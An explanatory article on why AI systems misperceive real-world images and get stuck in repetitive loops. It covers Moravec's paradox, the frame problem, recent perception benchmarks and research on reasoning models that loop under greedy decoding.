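# Why AI systems struggle with real-world perception and get stuck in loops

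## What perceiving and getting stuck mean for an AI system

Perception is the step in which an AI system turns input from a camera, screen or other sensor into information it can use to answer a question or choose an action. A system gets stuck when it repeats the same output, or cycles through the same few outputs, without getting closer to its goal. Poor perception and getting stuck have been problems since the beginning of robotics, and they persist despite very large gains in machine reasoning.

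*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published on 24 November, opens with recent achievements of language models: gold-medal performance at the world finals of competitive programming, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. It contrasts these with two picture questions that models from several companies got wrong. One shows coffee mugs, and the task is to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them, of which there are four. The other shows a neon sign, and the task is to name the colour of the third letter in each word.

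The best systems seldom fail this way. Of the 18 models in the test, the top five answered 96% to 98% of the 544 prompts correctly on a single try. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the prompts were ones that people find easy. (The researchers built the test from questions that had already tripped at least one model, so these figures are not error rates for pictures in general.)

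Most models that answer questions about pictures are vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. The model answers each question once, correctly or incorrectly. More can go wrong with an agent, a model that acts repeatedly and receives a new observation after each action. For example, an agent playing a video game may keep walking into the same wall even though each new screenshot shows that its character has not moved.

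### The perception-action cycle

Suppose a robot has to take a tea-cup from a cupboard, the main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. The robot's camera takes an image, and software finds the cupboard door in the image and chooses to pull the handle. After the arm pulls, the camera takes a second image, which should show whether the door is open. The robot then reaches inside if the door is open, or pulls again if it isn't. This sequence of observing, choosing, acting and observing again is called the perception-action cycle. When a language model chooses the actions, software called the harness passes it the observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

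The second look matters as much as the first. In *Robots That Rove*, Hans Moravec (1984), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early illustration of what happens when it fails. He sketched a program that sends a robot down a hall to fetch a cup from the room behind the third door. The program adds one to a count whenever its door recognizer reports a door. The recognizer misses the second door, which is poorly lit and covered in garish posters. Although every instruction runs exactly as written, the robot counts the third door as its second and turns in at the fourth, which opens onto a stairwell.

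Moravec's safeguard was a separate process that estimates the likelihood of a nearby drop and takes control when the estimate is high enough. It would stop the robot and back it away from the stairs, but it would not correct the count. In the design as sketched, control would then return to a fetching program that still has the wrong door, and the robot could well head for the same stairs again.

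Small errors also add up over a long task. The Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying robot retired in 1980, crossed a room in about twenty moves of one metre each, computing for about 15 minutes before each move. Moravec noted that every vision step had to be accurate for the journey to succeed. If each step were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the journey would succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time.

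### Why sensory data are open-ended

A chess program receives a complete description of its world. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, and the rules fix which moves are legal. A camera gives a computer only a rectangular array of numbers for the brightness or colour of each point. Moravec estimated that a good-quality image contains about a million of these numbers and called it an "undifferentiated mass of numbers". Nothing in the array marks where a cup ends and the shelf begins. Current models first convert the image into tokens, the units in which a model processes its input and output, but this conversion does not determine which tokens matter.

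There is also no fixed list of what may appear. The cup may be upside down or behind a bag of flour, or somebody may have hung a poster on the door. The first programs that joined a camera to a mechanical arm, around 1965, avoided this difficulty by working only with bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop. Even then, they located and grabbed a block only some of the time, although they ran on more powerful computers than the ones that had already handled chess and calculus. Shakey, a mobile robot of about 1970, needed clean walls and a few large smooth objects, and its vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp.

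What counts as relevant changes with the task, too, even when the images are identical. When the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard to make tea, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup, but when its job is to clean the cupboard, the relevant result is the bare patch of shelf.

Partial observability means that the current observation does not show everything that matters, such as what is behind a cupboard door, whether there is a spoon in a cup, or whether a closed door leads to an office or a stairwell. Two different situations can look identical, and a system that reacts only to the current image must then treat them the same way. The usual remedy is memory, such as Moravec's door count, but it helps only as long as the stored record is correct.

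### Moravec's paradox

Researchers noticed early that these things were harder to automate than mathematics. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec wrote that the hardest tasks to automate were those people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. His best-known statement of this point, now called Moravec's paradox, is in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving about was hard, perhaps impossible.

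Moravec gave two explanations in *Robots That Rove*. The first is that evolution has refined animals' senses and movements for about a billion years, while deep abstract thinking is a few thousand years old and people do it badly, so machines can match it more easily. The second is that computers were too slow. From what biologists had learned about the retina and the visual cortex, he estimated that vision programs in 1984 ran about 100,000 times slower than vertebrate vision, and that matching a whole brain would take a machine a million times more powerful than a medium-sized computer of the day. If computing power kept growing at its historical rate of a thousandfold per decade, machines would reach human equivalence in about 2004.

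The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested it, and that a fair test would need a sample drawn from all tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both. Researchers find neither group interesting, and if both are left out, the remaining tasks will show the pattern Moravec described whether or not it holds in general. Narayanan also observes that computer vision was the standard example of a hard problem until around 2012, when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, sharply improved object recognition.

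That last point refutes the strong form of the paradox, which holds that perception is close to impossible for machines. It is weaker evidence against Moravec's argument about computing power. On Narayanan's own account, the main ideas behind deep learning existed by the 1980s but the breakthrough had to wait for graphics processors, which is roughly what someone who blamed slow computers would have predicted.

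For learned models, success at a task that people find hard is still poor evidence of success at one they find easy, as the mug question shows. Narayanan's distinction between closed domains, which have fully specified rules, and open domains, which don't, also explains the failures better than the evolutionary story does. A camera image of an ordinary kitchen is a very open domain.

### The frame problem

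The second old idea is about what happens after an action. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who pioneered the use of logic in AI, tried to prove formally that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in conversation. They could not complete the proof because their premises did not rule out that looking in the telephone book makes the telephone disappear.

They could add a premise that the person still has the telephone, but then they would need a similar premise for every fact that each action leaves unchanged. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, that could mean up to *m* × *n* premises. A modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need close to 100,000, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. This is the frame problem in its narrow form.

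Logicians dealt with it by assuming by default that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, so they developed new logics in which a later fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. McCarthy (1985) considered the narrow problem essentially solved and wanted a different name for the general one, but the same term now covers both.

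The general problem is working out which facts are relevant to an action. When the robot lifts the cup out of the cupboard, it must update its record of where the cup is. The room temperature and the teapot's position stay the same, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Checking every stored fact after every movement soon becomes unworkable, and checking only the facts that the goal mentions would miss the spoon's new position.

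The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same point with a robot whose battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out without considering that this will also bring the bomb, which is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a robot that works through the side effects of its actions. It has just worked out that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about the turning of the wheels, when the bomb goes off. This second robot gets stuck because it considers so many side effects that it never acts. A list of rules for relevance would not obviously help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, explains that such rules depend on the context, and a system can recognize the context only by picking out its relevant features.

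The narrow problem mostly does not carry over to learned models, because a neural network has no list of logical sentences to which a programmer must add thousands of non-effects. The problem of relevance remains, in a changed form. The network still has to produce the right consequences and leave everything else alone, and it does so from patterns in its training data, with no guarantee that it will get this right.

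Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, found both kinds of slip in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Given a written description of a situation and a series of actions, the models sometimes altered objects that an action had not affected and sometimes failed to update objects that it had. Wu and Liu then had the models write out the state of every object after every action. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking state from 74% to 95% in a world of trucks and crates, but lowered it from 80% to 53% in a world of movement on a grid. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, so the numbers are of historical interest. The test was also easier in one respect, because the text had already named every object.

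Models that predict images show the problem more vividly. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict how a scene will develop, gives the example of a predicted sequence in which a cup falls smoothly and convincingly but passes through a solid table.

Some evidence points the other way. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a method in which a language model supplies what is relevant to a situation, and the system then reasons with a small model of only those things. Patterns learned from language and programs thus do part of what hand-written rules could not. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) gives language models the frame problem as a written prompt. This is a fair test of whether they can judge relevance, but not of perception, because the prompt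 already describes what there is to see, such as a bomb on a wagon.

### Three things people call a loop

People sometimes say that an AI system is caught in a "processing loop", an informal phrase that covers faults with different causes.

In a text loop, a model repeats the same words or digits without finishing. It receives no new information from outside, so only the text it is writing changes. Each repetition becomes part of the input for the next token, which can lead to more repetition. Training can encourage this.

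In an action loop, an agent repeats the same action or sequence of actions without progress, even though it receives a fresh observation of the world after every attempt. Either the observation does not contain the difference that matters, the model misreads the observation, or the model describes it correctly but repeats the action anyway. Moravec's robot, sent back to the stairs by a wrong count, would be in an action loop.

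Driverless vehicles that circle a block or stop in the road need separate treatment. A car that keeps circling a block may have a problem in its route-planning software rather than in its perception, even though it looks like an agent in an action loop. A stationary car may have stopped because no available move passed its safety checks, as its designers may have intended. The remedies also differ, because a little more randomness can end some text loops, but random manoeuvres would be unsafe in a car.

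### The arithmetic of being stuck

An agent in a simple game faces a wall and chooses "forward". The wall blocks it, so the next screenshot is identical to the last. If the agent's rule for choosing is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, it will keep choosing "forward" forever.

Determinism guarantees that an agent will repeat its move only if its *whole* input stays the same, including any notes or record of earlier moves. If the input includes a growing history, determinism alone does not explain why the agent repeats itself. Determinism can also produce longer loops. In a game with a finite number of situations and fixed rules, an agent with no memory and a deterministic choice rule must eventually return to an earlier situation. It then repeats the same sequence of moves, such as going back and forth between two rooms.

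Suppose the agent tries something else with probability *p* on each step, and assume for now that anything else gets it out. The probability that it is still stuck after *n* steps is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The agent always makes one try, and with probability 1 − *p* it is back where it began, so the average number of tries it needs to get out, *m*, satisfies *m* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*p*.

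| Chance of escape per step | Average tries to escape | Still stuck after 20 steps | Steps needed for a 95% chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never escapes | 100% | none is enough |
| 0.5% | 200 | 90% | 598 |
| 2% | 50 | 67% | 149 |
| 20% | 5 | 1% | 14 |

An agent with a 2% chance of trying something else needs 50 tries on average to escape, and it fails about two times in three if its budget is 20 steps. With a 20% chance, it fails about once in a hundred times. The 0.5% row is for an agent that tries something else 2% of the time when only one alternative in four works.

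In language models, a setting called temperature controls the randomness in the choice of the next token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and at temperature 1 the odds are 49 to 1 in favor of "forward", so it picks the other token 2% of the time. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, which lowers them to 7 to 1 and raises the chance of the other token to 12.5%. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 2,401 to 1, so the model takes about 2,400 tries on average to pick the other token. However, a higher temperature also adds randomness to the choices the model was getting right.

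All of these figures assume that the tries are independent, with the same chance of escape each time. Real agents often break that assumption. If a record of past moves makes repetition more likely, the agent is much less likely to escape than the table suggests. For example, if the chance of trying something else starts at 2% and halves after every failure, the agent has about a 96% chance of never escaping, however large its budget. If the record instead leads the agent to rule out each direction that has failed, it needs at most four tries to find the way out of a square with four sides and one exit. But the agent has to perceive each failure to rule that direction out. If it misreads the screenshot after a bump and records that it has moved, it won't rule out the blocked direction.

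## Picture questions that people find easy and models miss

Kelly and colleagues began *Humanity's First Exam* by collecting posts on X and Reddit where people shared elementary mistakes by newly released models. They added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary-level reasoning exams, for a total of 500 trial prompts. They sorted the skills these prompts required into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or identifying colours, then wrote new questions for each so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

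Each question in Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam had to isolate a single ability, and reviewers had to find it simple, relatable and shocking to see a leading model get wrong. At least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. This screening, done in May and June 2026, left 321 questions. At least three of four human raters correctly answered each question in the final set, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

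The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, each made up of an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include a picture and the rest are text only. The correct answer to the neon sign question is green, yellow, white, blue, blue, and one misread letter makes the whole answer wrong.

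### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models, which could not search the web or run code. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. The stricter score counts a family as passed only if the model answers all four prompts correctly four times each. Astra passed 92.4% of families, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. The top five had all solved every family at least once, so they fell short of 100% because their answers were inconsistent.

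Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% accuracy on a single attempt. The top five models scored 96% to 98%, so the exam is poor evidence that people see better than the best models on every simple picture.

Choosing questions that a model had gotten wrong makes models look weaker than they are on ordinary pictures, but the filter was not very strict. With five models and four tries each, a question that every model gets wrong 3% of the time would have a 46% chance of at least one error in the 20 tries (1 − 0.97²⁰, if the errors are independent). Many of the questions that got in were probably ones that models nearly always answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were also not on the panel, so nobody picked the questions for their particular mistakes. Having only one OpenAI model on the panel may have helped OpenAI a little, because questions that only its models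 get wrong had fewer chances to get in.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, but selection also affects this figure, since 58% of the prompts had pictures. Even so, these figures imply that a prompt with a picture produced, on average, about twice as many wrong answers as a text prompt, or more. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects another 23%, together about three-quarters of the visual errors.

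### From pixels to tokens

Tracing how a vision-language model processes a picture helps show where such errors could come from. Designs differ, and the companies behind the leading models publish few details, but a common design works as follows.

Software first resizes the picture if it is too large, then cuts it into small squares called patches. A patch 16 pixels on a side contains 256 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 768 numbers. The encoder, a neural network trained on images, converts each patch into a new list of numbers and adds information about the patch's position. Many layers then update each patch's list using information from the other patches, so the list for a plain white patch can come to represent part of a mug.

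Many models then merge neighbouring patches, often four at a time, and convert each group into an image token. The language model receives the image tokens and the question's tokens in a single sequence.

A picture 1,024 pixels square has 64 patches along each side, or 4,096 in total. Merging them in fours leaves 1,024 image tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a model is asked whether a line has a break in it. If the line is three pixels thick and the gap is three pixels long, the gap takes up 9 of the 1,024 pixels its token covers, or less than 1%.

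The gap may still survive. A token in a large model is typically a list of several thousand numbers, and the 32-by-32 square contains only 3,072, so there could be room for every pixel. Whether the gap survives depends on what the encoder learned to keep during training. Resizing is more likely to erase it. If software shrinks a photograph from 4,096 pixels wide to 1,024, a three-pixel gap becomes narrower than one pixel and blends into the line around it.

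The language model then has to find the right token through attention. For the token it is processing, it computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key for each token it can draw on. With *d* numbers in each list, the weight of token *i* is proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*), where *q* · *k*ᵢ is the sum of the products of the query's and key's matching entries. The model scales the weights to add up to one and mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions.

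Suppose one of the 1,024 image tokens matters, and the other 1,023 have equal scores. If the exponent for the relevant token is 5 higher than for the others, it gets 13% of the weight. If it is 8 higher, it gets 74%. This is a simplification, because real models run many such comparisons in parallel in every layer, but it shows how a detail can be present in the tokens and still have little effect on the answer. Counting is even harder because the model has to combine many tokens and include each object exactly once, even when a mug spans a dozen tokens or two mugs share one.

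### Why models misread pictures

One explanation for these misses is limited resolution, which researchers can partly test by letting models zoom in. *VIALS-AA*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 6 November 2026, gave models 161 tasks about scientific images, along with tools for inspecting images and running code. In one task, the model had to find protein spot 22 in an image of a gel, a material that separates proteins by weight, and read the spot's weight range from the vertical axis. The image was only 412 by 409 pixels.

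GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the exam's top scorer, made a copy four times as wide and four times as tall, and from it gave the correct range of 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Enlarging a picture spreads its detail over more tokens without adding information. With the 32-pixel squares of the example above, the original would fill about 165 tokens and the enlargement about 2,600.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer in more steps. It enlarged and cropped the image, measured the bands of known weight, increased the contrast and calculated the spot's weight from its position. Its measurements put the printed label "22" level with about 53 kilodaltons and the faint spot, 13 pixels lower, level with 48.7 kilodaltons. A model that can write code doesn't have to judge every distance by eye. *Humanity's First Exam* allowed no code, so it does not measure what such a model can do with its tools.

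But tools did not make the models reliable. Grok 4.7 viewed the gel image 20 times, with grids, reference lines and labelled pixels, and answered 50 to 70 kilodaltons. It appears to have measured the label and the arrow rather than the spot. When a model had to be right on all three tries, the best score over all 161 tasks was 64%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. More inspection did not reliably improve results either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%. These tasks are harder than counting mugs and some need scientific knowledge, so not every failure is one of perception. Artificial Analysis did not report the same models' scores without the tools, so it is unclear how much zooming helped.

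Limited resolution is a poor explanation for mistakes about where large objects are or which way they face. A second possible explanation is that training rewards describing a picture more than measuring what is in it. Much of the text that accompanies pictures on the internet is captions, and "coffee mugs on a café counter" fits a photograph of four mugs as well as one of seven. A model learning to predict such captions gains a lot from recognizing mugs and very little from counting them.

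The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* fit this account, since most of the visual mistakes concerned positions and counts, which captions tend to leave out. This evidence is only indirect. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training captions state counts and positions, and compare their errors.

The third candidate explanation is that expectations learned from text override the image. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from the AI company Elorian, gives some suggestive examples from a test of the visual judgements that people make without thinking. One question is whether two more white books would fit on a long run of library shelves filled with bound law journals. They would fit in the existing gaps. Another question, about a picture of horses pulling ploughs, is whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut,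 so they are. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space for the books and that the chains hung slack.

Someone might guess "too little space" about a library shelf without looking closely. Slack chains are a less likely guess for a working plough, so that mistake looks more like a failure to see. Elorian picked these examples for display, so they can't show how common such errors are. Grok's mistake with the gel may be related, with a clearly printed label drawing the model away from a faint spot. The cleanest way to separate errors in seeing from errors in reasoning is to give a model the same puzzle as a picture and as text, as researchers have done with the visual puzzles discussed later.

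These problems were already known in 2024, when the paper *Vision language models are blind* reported that the leading models of the day often could not tell whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. "Blind" was too strong a word even then, and those models are now far out of date.

### What longer reasoning can and cannot do

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Reasoning can't recover a detail that is missing from the tokens. Suppose two photographs differ only in a faint wisp of steam, and the encoder converts both into identical tokens. The model will give the same answers to both with the same probabilities, however long it reasons first. If the two photographs are equally common, it will be right about whether there is steam 50% of the time. Zooming in avoids this limit because a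 crop of the original file is a new image, with new tokens.

Complete loss of the detail doesn't fit the best models' results very well, though. A model's encoder normally produces the same tokens each time it receives the same picture, and the top five models solved every family in the exam at least once. They may have guessed the number of mugs without steam, which is likely to be small, but a model is unlikely to guess five colours in the right order. In many cases, then, the detail probably reached the tokens, but the model read it correctly only on some tries. More reasoning can help with failures like these, for example if the model goes through the mugs one at a time.

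### Fifty looks in a row

A person who asks one question about one photograph may never notice a 3% error rate, but an agent looks again after every action. If each look is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through 50 looks without a mistake is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.9% accuracy per look.

But errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads a glossy door once will probably misread it again from the same spot. In the table, accuracy stays at 97%, and only the clustering of errors varies.

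| How errors bunch over 50 looks | Chance of no mistake | Average number of mistakes when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Every look is independent | 22% | 1.9 |
| Ten scenes of five looks, each scene all right or all wrong | 74% | 5.7 |
| All 50 looks right or all 50 wrong | 97% | 50 |

The average over all runs is 1.5 mistakes in each row. When mistakes are bunched together, a run is more likely to have none, but a run that has any tends to have more of them. An agent can often recover from one bad look if the next one is good, but an agent that misreads the same door on five consecutive looks may get stuck trying to walk through it each time.

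*Humanity's First Exam* shows this kind of bunching. If the top five models' errors had been independent and spread evenly over all prompts, 97% accuracy would have meant passing about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). They passed 86%, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in a minority of families.

Different models also tend to miss the same things. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 items covering 21 perceptual abilities. All eight failed the same 461 items (16%) in all three runs. If each model had failed a random half of the items, all eight would have failed the same item only 0.4% of the time. A few of the 461 may have wrong answer keys, which would also make every model appear to fail. The 16% figure also predates the addition of GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities.

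Shared errors weaken the common safeguard of asking several times and taking the majority answer. If three answers are each 97% likely to be correct and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If all three share the same errors, the majority is wrong 3% of the time, the same as a single answer. The three models that agreed about the plough chains would have outvoted a correct fourth. Moving the camera or enlarging part of the image is more promising than repeating the question, because it changes the input.

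### The images that agents meet

Screens, rooms and game scenes are harder for models than the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam*. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, October 2026) tests models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 23 existing datasets, with 200 each on websites and apps, first-person videos, games, robotics and spatial planning. The best of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 58.5% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The test included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 but none of the newest models as of December 2026.

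Selection makes models look weaker here as well. Only about 22% of the candidate questions were kept, and reviewers removed some of the others because they were too easy. They also removed or repaired many that had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question was about which step to take next, on a pictured phone screen, to delete a Lyft account. The intended answer was to tap the Lyft icon, but another option, "open app drawer", would have led to the same app.

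Models scored lowest on questions about websites and apps, averaging about 29%, barely above guessing. Many of these questions require visual grounding, which means linking words or plans to the right objects and positions in an image. The answer options are often pairs of coordinates, and some of the wrong ones lie close to the right button. A model may therefore identify the right button and still choose the wrong coordinates.

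Gupta and colleagues classified the mistakes of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On websites and apps, 78% were grounding errors, in which the model identified the goal but failed to locate the right element. In games, 71% came from misreading the scene, and in robotics, 65% came from misjudging where things were. Misinterpreting the task was rare. Gemini itself assigned the categories, using the correct answers and its own written reasoning, and the researchers checked 100 of the assignments by hand. The written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answers, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

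Extended reasoning may help models with perception. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 38.2% to 55.0% when it reasoned at length, and its score on websites and apps rose from 16% to 47%. The screenshots were the same in both conditions, so much of the information it needed must already have been in its image tokens. A record of earlier actions also helped. When Gupta and colleagues removed it from two sets of phone-navigation questions, the average accuracy of five models fell by about 10%.

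*AgentVQA* uses still images and recorded videos, so it doesn't test how models handle the consequences of their actions, but it may still partly predict this. Across 12 models, the ranking on its spatial planning questions closely matched the ranking in SpatialWorld, a test in which agents act inside simulations (a correlation of 0.895, where 1 is a perfect match). The overall *AgentVQA* ranking matched results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, much less closely, at 0.59, so skill at hard science questions is a fairly weak guide to how well a model understands the scenes an agent works in.

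Longer reasoning did not help every model. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a small model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, scored 35.4%, below its base version's 36.3%. One question showed a video of a person putting shapes on a table. The model's chain of thought described a small triangle, then a large circle, then another triangle next to the circle. It then wrote that the person placed another triangle next to the circle and the triangle, and got stuck in a loop repeating that sentence. By then it was probably continuing its own text rather than describing the video.

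## Reasoning models that repeat the same text

A video triggered the text loop in GLM-4.1V-Thinking, but reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, also get stuck on written math problems. These problems require no perception because the full problem is in the input from the start, so if a model repeats itself on one, the cause must be how it chooses the next token.

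Language models have long tended to repeat themselves. In 2020 Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that models such as GPT-2 produced bland, repetitive text when software kept picking the most likely continuation. They proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, as a remedy. It picks the next token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, often 90% or 95%. In 2022 Jin Xu and colleagues found that a sentence becomes more probable each time a model repeats it. In 2023 Huayang Li and colleagues traced repetition in models' output to repetition in their training text.

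Looping became less severe as training data improved and models grew, but it returned with reasoning models, as Pipis, Garg and colleagues describe in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They suspect the cause is the training text, which contains a lot of backtracking and rechecking.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model tried each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The researchers also tried a looser test (10 tokens, 10 times), but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long algebraic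 expression that the solution needed repeatedly.

Every model looped at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B is a small model that learned by imitating the written reasoning of a larger one, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, it looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. If the small model had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so most of its looping must come from something it learned imperfectly.

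Problem difficulty also affected how often models looped. The researchers ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the hardest third with the easiest third under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hard problems and 13% at the easy ones. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on their easy problems, because they often found the answer and then repeatedly wrote that they would now present it in plain text. That kind of loop can only happen on a problem the model has solved.

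One problem asks for the probability that the last of six alphabetized two-letter words contains a G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly wrote that each word is just its two letters in order. The researchers cut the text off where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers also drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for the ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

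### When repeating is the likeliest single step

Suppose at some point in a proof the teacher takes the useful next step 70% of the time and otherwise restates an earlier fact. A perfect student would learn the same probabilities, and greedy decoding would always choose the useful step. Pipis and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 what happens if the student cannot work out which step is useful.

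Suppose there are *n* equally common kinds of situation. In situation *i*, the training text continues with a useful action *a*ᵢ, specific to that situation, with probability 1 − *p*. It continues with an easy action *a*₀, which is the same in every situation, with probability *p*. Restating a fact is one example of an easy action. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them, *q*₀ for the easy action and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for the useful ones.

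Training lowers the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to whatever the text does next. Here that average is

*L* = −*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) × (log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ)

and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so a small increase must be worth the same for every action. It is worth *p*/*q*₀ for the easy action and (1 − *p*)/(*n* *q*ᵢ) for each useful one. If the common value is *μ*, then *q*₀ = *p*/*μ* and *q*ᵢ = (1 − *p*)/(*nμ*). These add up to 1/*μ*, so *μ* must be 1, which gives

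*q*₀ = *p* and *q*ᵢ = (1 − *p*)/*n*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, each useful action gets a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than half the easy action's 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the easy action. If that action leads back to the same situation, the model chooses it again.

The student's estimate for the easy action is correct, and 70% of its probability still goes to useful actions. But greedy decoding picks the single most likely action, and that 70% is divided among five useful actions, leaving 14% for each. Greedy decoding chooses repetition whenever *n*, the number of useful actions the student can't tell apart, is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the easy action. For *p* = 0.3, it chooses repetition when there are three useful actions (0.23 each) but not when there are two (0.35 each). Even if the easy action makes up only 5% of the training text,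 greedy decoding chooses it once the student confuses 20 useful ones.

### The star-graph experiment

To test this mechanism, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on a route-finding puzzle written entirely as numbers. The map is a star with five branches, each a chain of points running from a central root to a tip. The starting point connects to the root, and one of the five tips is the goal. The network receives a list of the connections, the start and the goal, and must write out a walk to the goal. The points get new numbers in every puzzle, so the network cannot memorize a route.

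The example walks moved one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn because the start is always given. Moving forward is easy too, except at the root, where five connections lead outward and the right one depends on which chain ends at the goal. In an earlier study, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan found that networks trained to predict the next token fail to learn this choice.

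The network, with about 85 million parameters, behaved much as the proposition predicts. With greedy decoding, many of its walks went back and forth between the start and the root until they ran out of tokens. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter branches, the same network learned which branch to take at the root and stopped looping.

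Smaller networks looped even with the short branches. A two-layer network went back from the root to the start about 10 times per puzzle, and a one-layer network about 53 times. A useful step can be hard to learn because the training method doesn't find it or because the network is too small to represent it, and both problems lead to looping.

The star graph is much simpler than a mathematics contest. In real text, it is hard to tell where one action ends and another begins, so nobody has measured *n* for a real model. The G problem fits the mechanism well, because the student assigned so little probability to the steps its teacher found.

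### The same mistake at every restart

A model can also loop when there is nothing difficult to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each example walk followed a randomly chosen branch, out of five, to its tip and returned to the root if the tip was not the goal. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a 20% probability at every visit to the root. The trained network came close, with errors of a few percentage points.

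Pipis and colleagues found that the network's small errors persisted from one visit to the next. Its top-ranked branch stayed the same between consecutive visits 80% of the time, compared with about 20% if the errors had been independent on each visit. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked option, so even a tiny preference made the network keep choosing the same wrong branch. It visited its most-used branch about 12 times per puzzle on average and reached the goal in only 44% of puzzles.

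The second-ranked branch also stayed the same 60% of the time, although greedy decoding never picks it. This suggests that the network's estimates have a lasting bias, though the network may also have been copying its earlier choices, which were in its input.

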